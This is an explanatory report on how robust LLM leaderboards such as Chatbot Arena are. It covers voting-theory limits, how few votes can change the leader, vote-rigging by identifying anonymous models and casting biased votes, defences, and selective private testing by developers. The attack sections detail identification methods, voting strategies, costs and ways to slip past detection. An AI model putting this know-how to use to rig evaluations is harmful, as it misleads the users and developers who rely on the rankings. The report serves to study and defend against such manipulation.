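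Like every rule that uses only comparisons, the Borda count also cannot account for how much a preference matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, but for the minority, that information could decide whether they can afford college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from votes that record only which response each person prefers.

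### What the impossibility theorems rule out

It would be natural to look for a rule without these faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for turning individual rankings into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of opinions.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the rule places A above B.
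- The order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two.
- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the example shows. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about honesty. It covers any rule that uses voters' rankings to choose a single winner without relying on chance, when at least three candidates could win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, the rule always picks one particular voter's favourite.

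The Borda count does reward misreporting. If the six supporters of B had falsely placed A below C, A would have won only 40% of its comparisons, and B would have stayed first with 60%.

Arrow's theorem means that replacing the Bradley-Terry model with another rule based on rankings will always involve giving up some desirable property. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) concludes that an evaluator should therefore state which properties matter most for the purpose. The theorem proves only that every such rule fails for some combination of opinions, not that these combinations are common or that all rules are equally bad. Suppose voters differed only in how long they like responses to be, and each preferred the model closest to their own ideal length. Majority votes between pairs of models would then never form a cycle, and an evaluator could rank the models by those results.

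The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to Arena only loosely. Voters judge one anonymous pair of responses at a time instead of submitting a full ranking, so anyone who wants to gain by lying must first work out which models wrote the responses. The theorem is a reason to doubt that any counting rule could make honest voting the best strategy for everyone, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage dishonest voters could do.

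### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when the models and the ranking rule are fixed, a ranking may depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used a public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models. Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places, and removing two votes swapped them.

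Trying every possible pair of votes would have meant recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times. The researchers used influence functions instead, a statistical tool that estimates how much a result would change if one observation counted slightly less. For a single model, holding its opponents' scores fixed, removing one vote changes its strength by roughly

(predicted chance of winning − actual result) / (sum of p × (1 − p) over all its battles)

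where the actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the predicted chance of winning each battle. Take a model with 1,000 battles against equal opponents, so that the sum is 250. Removing one of its losses raises its strength by 0.5/250, or about 0.35 points of Arena score. If it had lost one battle to a much weaker model that it had a 90% chance of beating, removing that loss would raise its score by about 0.6 points. Surprising results therefore have the most influence.

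Huang and colleagues sorted the votes by their estimated influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the whole ranking exactly. Every change of leader they report is therefore real. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader, because some votes have a large effect only in combination.

Both votes were surprising losses for the second-placed version of GPT-4. One visitor had asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, which ranked far below. Another had asked for programming projects to put on a student's CV and preferred the answer from an even lower-ranked model. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's as clearly better. The votes may still have been honest and careful, and an evaluator who deleted votes for being surprising would be making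 the ranking fit their own expectations.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added or reversed votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or removing five changed the leader. Both teams also tested other datasets, including results from basketball and tennis.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
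|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text chat | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena, images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because a reversal takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. The web development figure of 179 breaks this pattern. It probably reflects a poor search rather than a ranking that is hard to change, since Huang and colleagues managed with 18. All figures in the table are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

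Rankings are harder to change when confidence intervals are taken into account, but a small number of votes can still change them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested one pair of neighbouring models lower in each table. Reversing the pair so clearly that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped took, on average, 13 times as many changes as swapping their order. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for example, swapping the order took 1 reversed vote and separating the intervals took 12. For first place, Huang and colleagues counted models with overlapping intervals as tied and found that removing 29 votes changed which models shared the top rank.

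### A fault in the method, or a near tie?

Both audits looked for the most damaging votes, but losing votes at random does much less harm. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

Most of the fragility comes from how close the top two models were. When the researchers removed the second-placed model from the Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they removed the second to fifth models, it required removing 63. Although every basketball game has a clear winner, rankings based on the results are similarly fragile because the best teams are also close in strength.

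The arithmetic of the scores leads to the same conclusion. When two models are almost evenly matched, reversing about 0.14% of one model's votes closes a one-point gap in Arena score. If the leading model has 40,000 votes and a 2-point lead, reversing about 115 of those votes would close the gap. Any scoring method would have trouble separating two models this close, including an exam with an answer key on which they differed by a question or two.

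Among the AI datasets, MT-Bench requires removing the largest share of votes to change the leader. It uses 80 prepared questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions explain the difference, but expertise cannot be the main reason. When they tested a version of MT-Bench with AI judges, changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of the votes, compared with 0.018% for Arena's data with AI judges. MT-Bench also compared only six models, of very different abilities, so its leader had a larger lead.

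A set of votes fixes the overall order much more firmly than it fixes first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes that would disturb Arena's full ranking most. The agreement between the old and new rankings was still about 0.985, on a scale where 1 means identical, and only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. The audits are therefore good evidence against reading much into a narrow first place, but weak evidence against the broad order of strong and weak models. Arena already acknowledges the uncertainty about narrow leads by printing a range of ranks beside each model.

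### Other ways to combine votes

The simplest alternative is to look for a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in a direct vote. In the example with ten voters, B is the Condorcet winner both before and after C arrives. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to the ranking of AI systems, points out that the Borda count can miss a Condorcet winner. But sometimes no such winner exists. Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one can also choose A for each of two groups of voters, but a different model when the groups' votes are combined.

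Ranking models only by their direct matchups would take more votes than Arena has. Its November 2026 table has 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs. If its 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would get about 100, and a win rate based on 100 votes is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Neighbouring models differ by a fraction of one point. The Bradley-Terry model needs far fewer votes because it pools the results of all the models. This pooling is also why a third model can affect the order of two others.

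Maximal lotteries deal with circles by treating the choice as a game. Two players each pick a model in secret, and the player whose model would win a head-to-head vote wins. Players may pick at random, with probabilities they choose. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each gets a third. Researchers have used the same kind of game to train models, in a method called Nash learning from human feedback.

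A lottery gives a set of joint winners instead of a full ranking, which may be more accurate when preferences form a cycle. It doesn't help with near ties. If A wins 50.1% of its votes against B, the lottery gives A all the probability, and reversing a few votes would give it all to B.

Haghtalab and colleagues try to solve the problem of the divided crowd. They call a list of the top k models stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of voters prefer it to every model on the list. In their divided crowd, the top three of A, B and C is unstable because 40% of voters prefer F to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third. A list of A, F and B would be stable.

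They tested this on simulated voters built from Arena data, with 20 models and 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule for lists of four or five models when voters within each category had very similar tastes, while the new methods never did. These methods would be hard to use on a live site because the platform would have to choose each voter's pairs based on their earlier answers, and get more comparisons from each voter as the list grew longer. The resulting list would help people find at least one model they like, but a model in fifth place would not necessarily be better on average than the one in sixth.

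An evaluator can also keep the Bradley-Terry model and show where it fits badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each response, which widens when people disagree about it. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the program which was which. The share of variation that the responses could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected the use of two standards from this drop. The test used single responses from one dataset, where the two standards often conflict, so differences in taste among Arena's voters may be harder to detect.

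## How many dishonest votes does it take to move a model, and what stops them?

Reversing three well-chosen votes changed the leader in the old Arena data, but nobody outside Arena can reverse a recorded vote. A dishonest voter can only add new votes, in whatever battles the site offers, without seeing the models' names. Under those conditions, rigging a ranking takes hundreds or thousands of votes, and the voter often has to go through many more battles than that to cast them.

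The attack has two steps. The first is deanonymisation, working out which model wrote an anonymous response. The second is biased voting, in which the attacker votes for the target model whenever it appears, or for its opponent if the aim is to lower the target's rank. Researchers have measured both steps, changing only copies of Arena's data and not the live ranking.

### Recognising a model by its words

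The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, every model tested gave the right model or company name more than 90% of the time when asked "Who are you?" But the reply usually gave only a family name, such as Llama, and Arena throws out conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so an attacker needs a method that works on ordinary answers.

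The researchers tested such a method on 22 models from six companies. They used eight kinds of prompt, including everyday questions in five languages, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. For every prompt, they trained a simple statistical program to separate the target model's responses from a mixture of the others, then tested it on responses left out of the training. The most accurate version counted only how often each word appeared.

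Length alone gave about 70% accuracy on this test for most models, compared with 50% for random guessing. Word counts gave between 92% and 96% on English questions, and more than 95% on the best kind of prompt for each model, which was often mathematics or a language other than English. A developer can recognise its own model even more easily, by keeping a record of what the model writes or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to the text.

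These figures depend on the attacker choosing the prompt and studying it beforehand. Fleisig and colleagues tested a harder case, in which other visitors had written the prompts. A quarter of the responses came from the target model, so random guesses would have been right 25% of the time. Among the researchers' most confident guesses, more than 80% were correct for most of the seven models that anyone can download and run, compared with between 40% and 50% for three OpenAI models available only through the company's service.

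The text models in these tests all date from 2023 and 2024, so the studies don't show whether the models now at the top of Arena are as easy to tell apart.

### Few votes, many battles

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* simulated an attack on 1,670,250 real Arena votes from 477,322 users to find out how many votes an attacker needs. Three of the 13 researchers belonged to the Arena team, which supplied the simulation software. The simulated attacker opened battles between randomly drawn models, identified the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for it when it appeared and otherwise abstained. The program recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

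| Model | Move | Votes it already had | Dishonest votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because the attacker cannot choose which models appear in a battle. With 129 models drawn evenly, each appears in about one battle in 65. Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to open 206,000 battles to cast them. Pushing the leader down to second took 557 votes and 35,000 battles.

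The vote totals probably understate how many votes the attacker would cast. The 95% figure comes from a test in which half the responses were the target's, but Claude would appear in only about 3,200 of 206,000 real battles. The program would spot it in about 3,000 of those. If it also mistook another model for Claude in 5% of the other battles, it would make roughly 10,000 false identifications. The reported total of 3,127 votes is close to the number of battles that would include Claude, so it seems to leave out votes cast by mistake. Those votes would be spread over many models and do little to the ranking, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

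The number of dishonest votes needed depends mainly on the score gap to close and how many votes the model already has. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, adding wins equal to 1% of its existing votes raises its Arena score by about 3.4 points. A model with 40,000 votes therefore needs roughly 230 extra wins to gain 2 points, which is about the gap between neighbours in November 2026. Wins over weak opponents raise the score less because the existing scores already predict them.

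By the same arithmetic, a runner-up with 40,000 votes would have needed roughly 800 extra wins against equally rated models to close the 7-point lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held on 22 November 2026. If Arena drew evenly from 100 active models, which is only an assumption, an attacker would have had to open about 40,000 battles to get those wins.

New models are easier to move. One with 3,000 votes gains 2 points from about 17 extra wins. It may also appear more often, since LMArena (2025) gave new models five times the usual weight in the draw for matchups until they had 3,000 votes. Once honest votes bring the model's total to 40,000, those 17 wins add less than a fifth of a point.

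### Gaining rank from other models' battles

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves most battles unused. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that votes between two other models can also change the target's rank, because Arena calculates all the scores together.

If the target ranks just below a rival, a vote against the rival in any battle helps the target about as much as a win of its own, because it lowers the rival's score. Votes can also lower the rival's score indirectly. If a third model that the rival has often beaten starts losing more battles, that model's score falls, and the rival's earlier wins against it count for less.

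Min and colleagues simulated dishonest voting using 1.7 million Arena votes covering 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity and used 20,000 battles, voting only for the target raised it by about 4 places on average. Voting in every battle raised it by about 10. They also say hundreds of votes can be enough to gain rank, but a gain of ten places took thousands.

Less favourable conditions reduced the gains without removing them. In tests where the target started in 92nd place, the strategy still raised it 4 to 6 places when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles. The target rose 5 or 6 places even if it never appeared in a battle. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place.

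For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a program to tell 25 models apart and used its guesses to attack a smaller ranking built from about 23,000 votes. An attacker with access to the full voting record raised the target model about 5 places on average, and one who could see only the published scores raised it about 3. Voting only for the target raised it fewer than 2 places, even with perfect identification.

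Voting in every battle requires the attacker to recognise every model, which is harder than recognising one. Most of the targets also ranked far below the top, in a range where many models have similar scores and a small change in score can move a model past several others. A gain of ten places from 92nd is therefore weak evidence about how easily an attacker could move a model into first place.

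### How the number grows with the table

Fleisig and colleagues tested a wider range of starting places in November 2026. For each model in their dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes, they added up to 10,000 dishonest votes in randomly drawn battles. Two strategies decided each vote:

- The slower strategy recalculated the scores for each possible choice and took the one that helped the target most. It raised models by up to 20 places. Of the 55 models, 23 rose more than ten places and eight reached the top five.
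- The faster strategy voted for the target when it appeared and otherwise reversed the honest vote. It raised models by up to 15 places but worked better near the top, taking 15 models into the top five.

Gaining only 2 or 3 places took far fewer votes, under 2,000 or 2% of the dataset. The models that moved most easily sat just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores. These results assume that the attacker identifies the models correctly. The same team's tests on OpenAI's models suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

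The researchers then varied the size of the dataset from a quarter of the original to twice as large, making the larger versions by drawing repeatedly from the existing votes. Manipulating the same percentage of votes raised a model's rank by nearly the same amount at every size, so the number of dishonest votes needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where the effect of extra wins depends on their share of a model's existing votes.

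Arena's main text table had 9.2 million votes in November 2026. If the percentages carried over, gaining 2 or 3 places would take up to 185,000 dishonest votes, and the largest gains would take about 920,000. These figures are rough because the table has many more models and their scores are spaced differently. Fleisig and colleagues expect the attack to be more practical on Arena's smaller tables, such as those for programming and search, which have about as many votes as their dataset.

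### Image models are easier to recognise

Some rankings compare models that make pictures from written descriptions. The sites that run them usually choose the prompts themselves, but two studies found that this does not keep the models anonymous.

In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) generated images with 19 models, using 280 prompts from a public ranking run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A program converted each image into a list of numbers describing its content and style. For each prompt, one model's images had similar numbers and usually formed a cluster separate from other models' images. By matching an unknown image to the nearest cluster, the researchers identified the right model about 87% of the time, and about 99% of the time on a few prompts chosen for this purpose.

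Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, with 22 models and a better way of turning images into numbers. They identified the exact model 91% of the time without choosing the prompts. They were right 99% of the time when they only had to say whether an image came from one particular model.

This accuracy is expensive because the attacker has to generate new comparison images for every prompt. Five images from each model gave about 85% accuracy and cost about $5.40 per prompt. For 10,000 battles with different prompts, identification alone would therefore cost about $54,000. The researchers call the cost of each image negligible for a large organisation.

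A developer could save money by generating comparison images only with its own model, but it would identify its images less accurately. At one setting, this method missed 35% of the developer's images and wrongly flagged 6% of other models' images. If 22 models appeared equally often, about two-thirds of the flagged images would come from other models. A stricter setting reduced the 6% to 1%, but found only 37% of the developer's images.

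A site can make it harder to identify which model made an image by altering each image slightly before showing it. The smallest change tested in the 2026 study reduced identification accuracy from 90% to 75%, and the largest reduced it to 46%. Larger changes were more visible, so voters would be judging something slightly different from what the model made. To work out the change, the site would also have to generate an image with every other model for each prompt. It could instead choose prompts that lead the models to produce similar images, but then voters would have little to compare.

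### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* sets out the price of an attack on a text ranking in a formula:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of identification

Here N is the number of actions the attacker takes, such as opening a battle or voting, and m is the number one account can take before the site blocks it.

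If a site has no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action is almost free. The only real cost is identifying which model wrote a response, which the researchers put at no more than $440. That covers 50 responses to each of 200 prompts from 30 models, at $2.20 per prompt. The researchers note that Arena has always had some defences, so this estimate doesn't describe the cost of attacking Arena itself.

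This example estimates how much defences add to the cost of the 206,000 battles needed to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place. It assumes, for illustration, that an account costs $1 and that getting past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from programs, costs $0.002. The limits on battles per account are also assumptions. For simplicity, each battle counts as one action.

| Defences | Accounts | CAPTCHAs | Identification | Total |
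|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $440 | $440 |
| Login, CAPTCHA, 100 battles per account | $2,060 | $412 | $440 | $2,912 |
| Login, CAPTCHA, 4 battles per account | $51,500 | $412 | $440 | $52,352 |
| Login, CAPTCHA, 100 battles per account, a new prompt for every battle | $2,060 | $412 | $453,200 | $455,672 |

At these prices, the CAPTCHA adds little protection. A strict limit on each account and a rule against reusing prompts provide most of it. But even the attack in the second row requires 2,060 accounts, and creating and running them unnoticed may be harder than paying for them.

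### Login, limits and fresh prompts

The two measures that add most to the cost also have the largest effects on honest users, or may fail against a better-prepared attacker.

Requiring users to log in with an email address, phone number or social media profile means that an attacker has to pay for each account, while most honest users already have one of these and pay nothing. But the researchers warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous, which could change the prompts and votes that the site collects. The login also has to be compulsory, since an attacker can ignore an optional one.

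The team suggests setting the rate limit from honest users' habits, for example at their median number of actions. Up to half of honest users would then want to do more than the site allowed. The users in the simulation data had cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a limit near that level would force an attacker to buy tens of thousands of accounts. It would also restrict the most committed voters, whom Arena currently invites to vote as often as they like. Limiting each internet connection is less intrusive than requiring a login, but it can affect everyone in an office or university that shares a connection.

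CAPTCHAs mainly stop simple automated attacks, because commercial services will solve them for a small fee. They also interrupt honest users or, in their less visible forms, track how visitors behave.

**Fresh prompts.** The site can ignore or discount votes on prompts it has seen before. The $453,200 in the table is calculated by assuming that an attacker must pay $2.20 to prepare for each new prompt under this defense. Honest users lose votes too, because many of them type the same greetings and well-known riddles.

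Min and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. They trained one program on 4,000 prompts, and on new prompts it chose the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time, with no extra preparation for each prompt. They also collected responses from three models through Arena, and the program identified the model behind 161 of the 180 responses to new prompts. If these responses were no longer than those in the $440 estimate and cost the same, the training text would cost at most about $260. Fresh prompts may therefore make identification less accurate without making it much more expensive. Fresh prompts also don't stop a developer from recognising its own model by a watermark.

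Fleisig and colleagues also suggest limiting how many battles people can view without voting. This would block an attacker who waits for the target model to appear, but it would also affect honest visitors who only want to read the responses. An attacker could get around the limit by voting in the other battles too.

### Finding dishonest voters by their votes

A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting records. The likelihood test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* works in four steps:

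1. Estimate from past votes how often honest users choose each model.
2. Multiply the probabilities of all the votes that the user has cast.
3. Simulate many honest users and calculate the same product for each.
4. Flag the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated records are as improbable as the real one.

Among the 477,322 users in the simulation data, a 1% rate of false alarms would mean up to about 4,800 honest people.

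The test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in these battles, because their votes looked normal.

The researchers therefore tried publishing slightly altered scores. An attacker who copied the public ranking would also copy its errors, while honest users would not, because they judge the responses themselves. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but also gave every reader a less accurate ranking.

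The alterations to the published scores might have to be large. If honest users choose model C over model D 45% of the time and the site publishes scores that imply 55%, it has moved the gap between the two by 70 points of Arena score. Only 39 points separated the 1st and 20th models on 18 November 2026. Even then, someone who copies the published scores would vote only slightly differently from an honest user. On average, it would take about 230 votes on such pairs before their record was 100 times more likely to have come from a copier than from an honest user.

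Two defences can also work against each other. In this example, limiting each account to 100 battles raises the attacker's costs but leaves the site with too few votes from each account to judge whether the account is honest.

Min and colleagues tested three defences in their own simulations. One suspended users who had given the same non-committal answer, such as skipping or declaring a tie, 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every battle that didn't include the target model, but it could not catch an attacker who varied their votes in those battles.

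The likelihood test detected attackers who used random votes, as well as one of the two strategies for voting in every battle. When an attacker using that strategy cast about a fifth of the votes honestly, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The other strategy, which relies only on the published scores, was hard to detect even without honest votes mixed in.

The third defence deleted surprising votes, regardless of which account cast them. If the scores implied that one model had more than a 70% chance of winning, the site discarded any vote for its opponent. This cut the gain from voting in every battle from about ten places to six or seven, but the filter also discards honest votes. If 75% of people prefer one model to another, it deletes the votes of the other 25%, and the remaining record shows the favourite winning every time. The filter also wouldn't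 remove any votes in battles between today's leading models, because their scores differ by less than the 147 points that a 70% chance of winning requires.

### Arena's safeguards

Arena had bot protection, limits on voting and checks for malicious users before the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024. In May 2025, LMArena published a longer list of safeguards:

- The internet security company Cloudflare screened all traffic for automated attacks.
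- Google's reCAPTCHA checked every chat and every vote.
- Each internet address had a daily limit on votes.
- The site removed extra copies of the most common prompts.
- Staff delayed new rankings so that they could deal with problems by hand.

The company also planned an optional login and further statistical checks.

Arena strengthened two filters in July 2025. The filter for repeated prompts limits the number of votes kept on the most common prompts, and removes about 10% of all votes. The filter for questions that try to reveal a model's identity covers less than 4%. Arena has also filtered abnormal voting patterns since September 2025, but has not published the test, the threshold or the number of people affected. Secrecy makes this filter harder to evade, but also prevents outsiders from checking how many dishonest votes it catches and how many honest ones it removes.

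The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) no longer list security measures, and neither does the later version from the autumn. Arena may still use all the earlier safeguards, but visitors cannot confirm this from its published rules.

Arena also now promises to release less of its voting data. In 2025, LMArena said it would share every vote used for the public ranking, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under the 2026 rules, it promises only a fraction of the data. In Min and colleagues' realistic test, attackers with the full record gained about two more places than those who saw only the scores, so withholding votes offers some protection. But it also makes suspicious votes that Arena has missed harder for independent researchers to find.

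The battles that Arena starts in the middle of ordinary chats have noticeably increased its daily vote count, which may make manipulation harder even without detecting anyone. If the extra votes are honest, an attacker needs proportionally more dishonest ones to get the same effect.

### Hired voters

No study has tested whether Arena's defences would stop a real attack. Researchers had good reason not to, because a successful attack would have corrupted a ranking that people use. The simulations therefore show what a given number of dishonest votes would do if Arena counted them all, but not how many would get through.

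Real people would be the hardest attackers to stop. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* acknowledges that preventing a well-funded attack is almost impossible, because the attacker could hire many users whose votes look legitimate. Assuming each battle takes a minute and workers earn $10 an hour, opening 206,000 battles would take about 3,400 hours and cost about $34,000, not counting the cost of recruiting people and helping them recognise the target.

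These workers could vote honestly in every battle that didn't include the target. In Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers who did this raised the target by as many places as those who skipped those battles. Someone who voted in 100 battles among 129 models would meet the target once or twice, and would often have preferred its response anyway. On average, fewer than one of their 100 votes would differ from an honest voter's.

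## Can a developer gain rank by choosing which models to submit?

A developer can climb Arena's table without a single dishonest vote, because it decides which of its models the voters see. Researchers have studied three ways of doing this:

- testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the one that scores best
- entering a clone, which is a second copy or near copy of a model, as if it were a separate one
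- entering some other model that the developer's own model beats more often than a rival does.

### Twenty-seven versions before one launch

The main evidence on private testing comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's published data left out battles with unreleased models, so the team collected its own data from January to March 2025. Its program opened about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in such battles, and the program declared only ties, so it should not have affected the ranking.

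The answers pointed to 64 unreleased models from ten organisations. Meta had 27 on the main text table and 16 on the table for models that read images. Google had ten on the text table and Amazon had seven. The team found none from university laboratories. Meta's 27 text-table models appeared shortly before it launched Llama 4, and the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one model then entered the public ranking in second place.

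These counts are approximate because a model's output can misidentify its maker, as when Arena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. Some of Meta's 27 models named Meta dozens of times, but two did so only once. The count could also be too low, since the program encountered 14 other unreleased models that it could not identify.

### What luck is worth

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even when the versions are equally good. Each score combines a version's true strength with luck in the votes, and the highest score usually belongs to a lucky version. Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is higher on average than a single score, as long as the scores vary at all.

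The proof doesn't give the size of the gain. For equally good versions, it is

average gain = standard error of one score × c

where c is how far the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies above the middle, on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and one based on 1,000 votes, Arena's current minimum, about 11 points.

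| Equal versions tested | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions a developer submits. In November 2026, 13 points gained by luck would have moved a model up about six places near the top of Arena's table.

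LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar figure from its own simulation, in which testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. LMArena calls this gain minimal and says it shrinks to zero as new visitors vote.

How quickly an advantage from luck shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If it keeps all 3,000, then 2,000 new votes reduce a 13-point advantage to about 8 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. If Arena drops the old votes when the model is released and uses only new ones for the public ranking, the advantage disappears at once, as Hays and colleagues point out.

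### The same model, submitted twice

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried the method on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within normal statistical noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, and at that precision two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The experiment still supports the complaint, because a developer that submits two identical copies and publishes only the higher score gains an average of 6 points from noise of this size.

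The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Voters probably did prefer one version to the other, even though the intervals for their scores also overlapped. If the intervals are at the 95% level, two equally well-liked models would show a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

### Choosing among versions that really differ

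New votes remove the part of a developer's gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from real differences between versions. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The best observed score will be about 18 points above the average. About 13 of those points will remain after more voting because voters really do prefer that version, while the other 5 are luck and will disappear.

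LMArena considers this a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model, which the public then gets to use. Singh and colleagues object that not every developer had the same chance. In one of their simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger one by picking from several versions while its rival submitted only one. The version that Arena's visitors like best also may not be the best for other people or other work.

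Nobody outside the companies knows how much real versions differ, so the two sides disagree widely about the total gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points from testing 20 versions and about 100 points from testing ten. These figures cannot both be right, because testing more versions cannot lower the average gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores.

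A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times what luck alone produces with 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain would come from real differences between versions. LMArena's figure of 11 points measures only luck, because it comes from simulating identical models.

### Who could test, and who was asking

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The Decoder quoted the team as saying it tried to satisfy every request "within our capacity". But LMArena promised that future rules would explicitly allow all developers to test several versions, so a small laboratory could have read the earlier rules without learning that this was possible.

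Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes on Arena. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began after the researchers noticed that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested models privately before that period, and that it did so then to measure the advantage.

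Both sides had something to gain, and LMArena's business depends on trust in its ranking. The effect of luck can be calculated without trusting either side. Singh and colleagues collected the data behind the count of Meta's versions themselves, but LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply.

### Unequal exposure and quiet removals

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

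These peaks come from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, so they overstate the usual rates for the same reason that the best of several scores overstates a model's strength. But luck cannot explain a tenfold difference. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but does not in itself raise the score. It also gives the developer more of the public's prompts, which can serve as training data.

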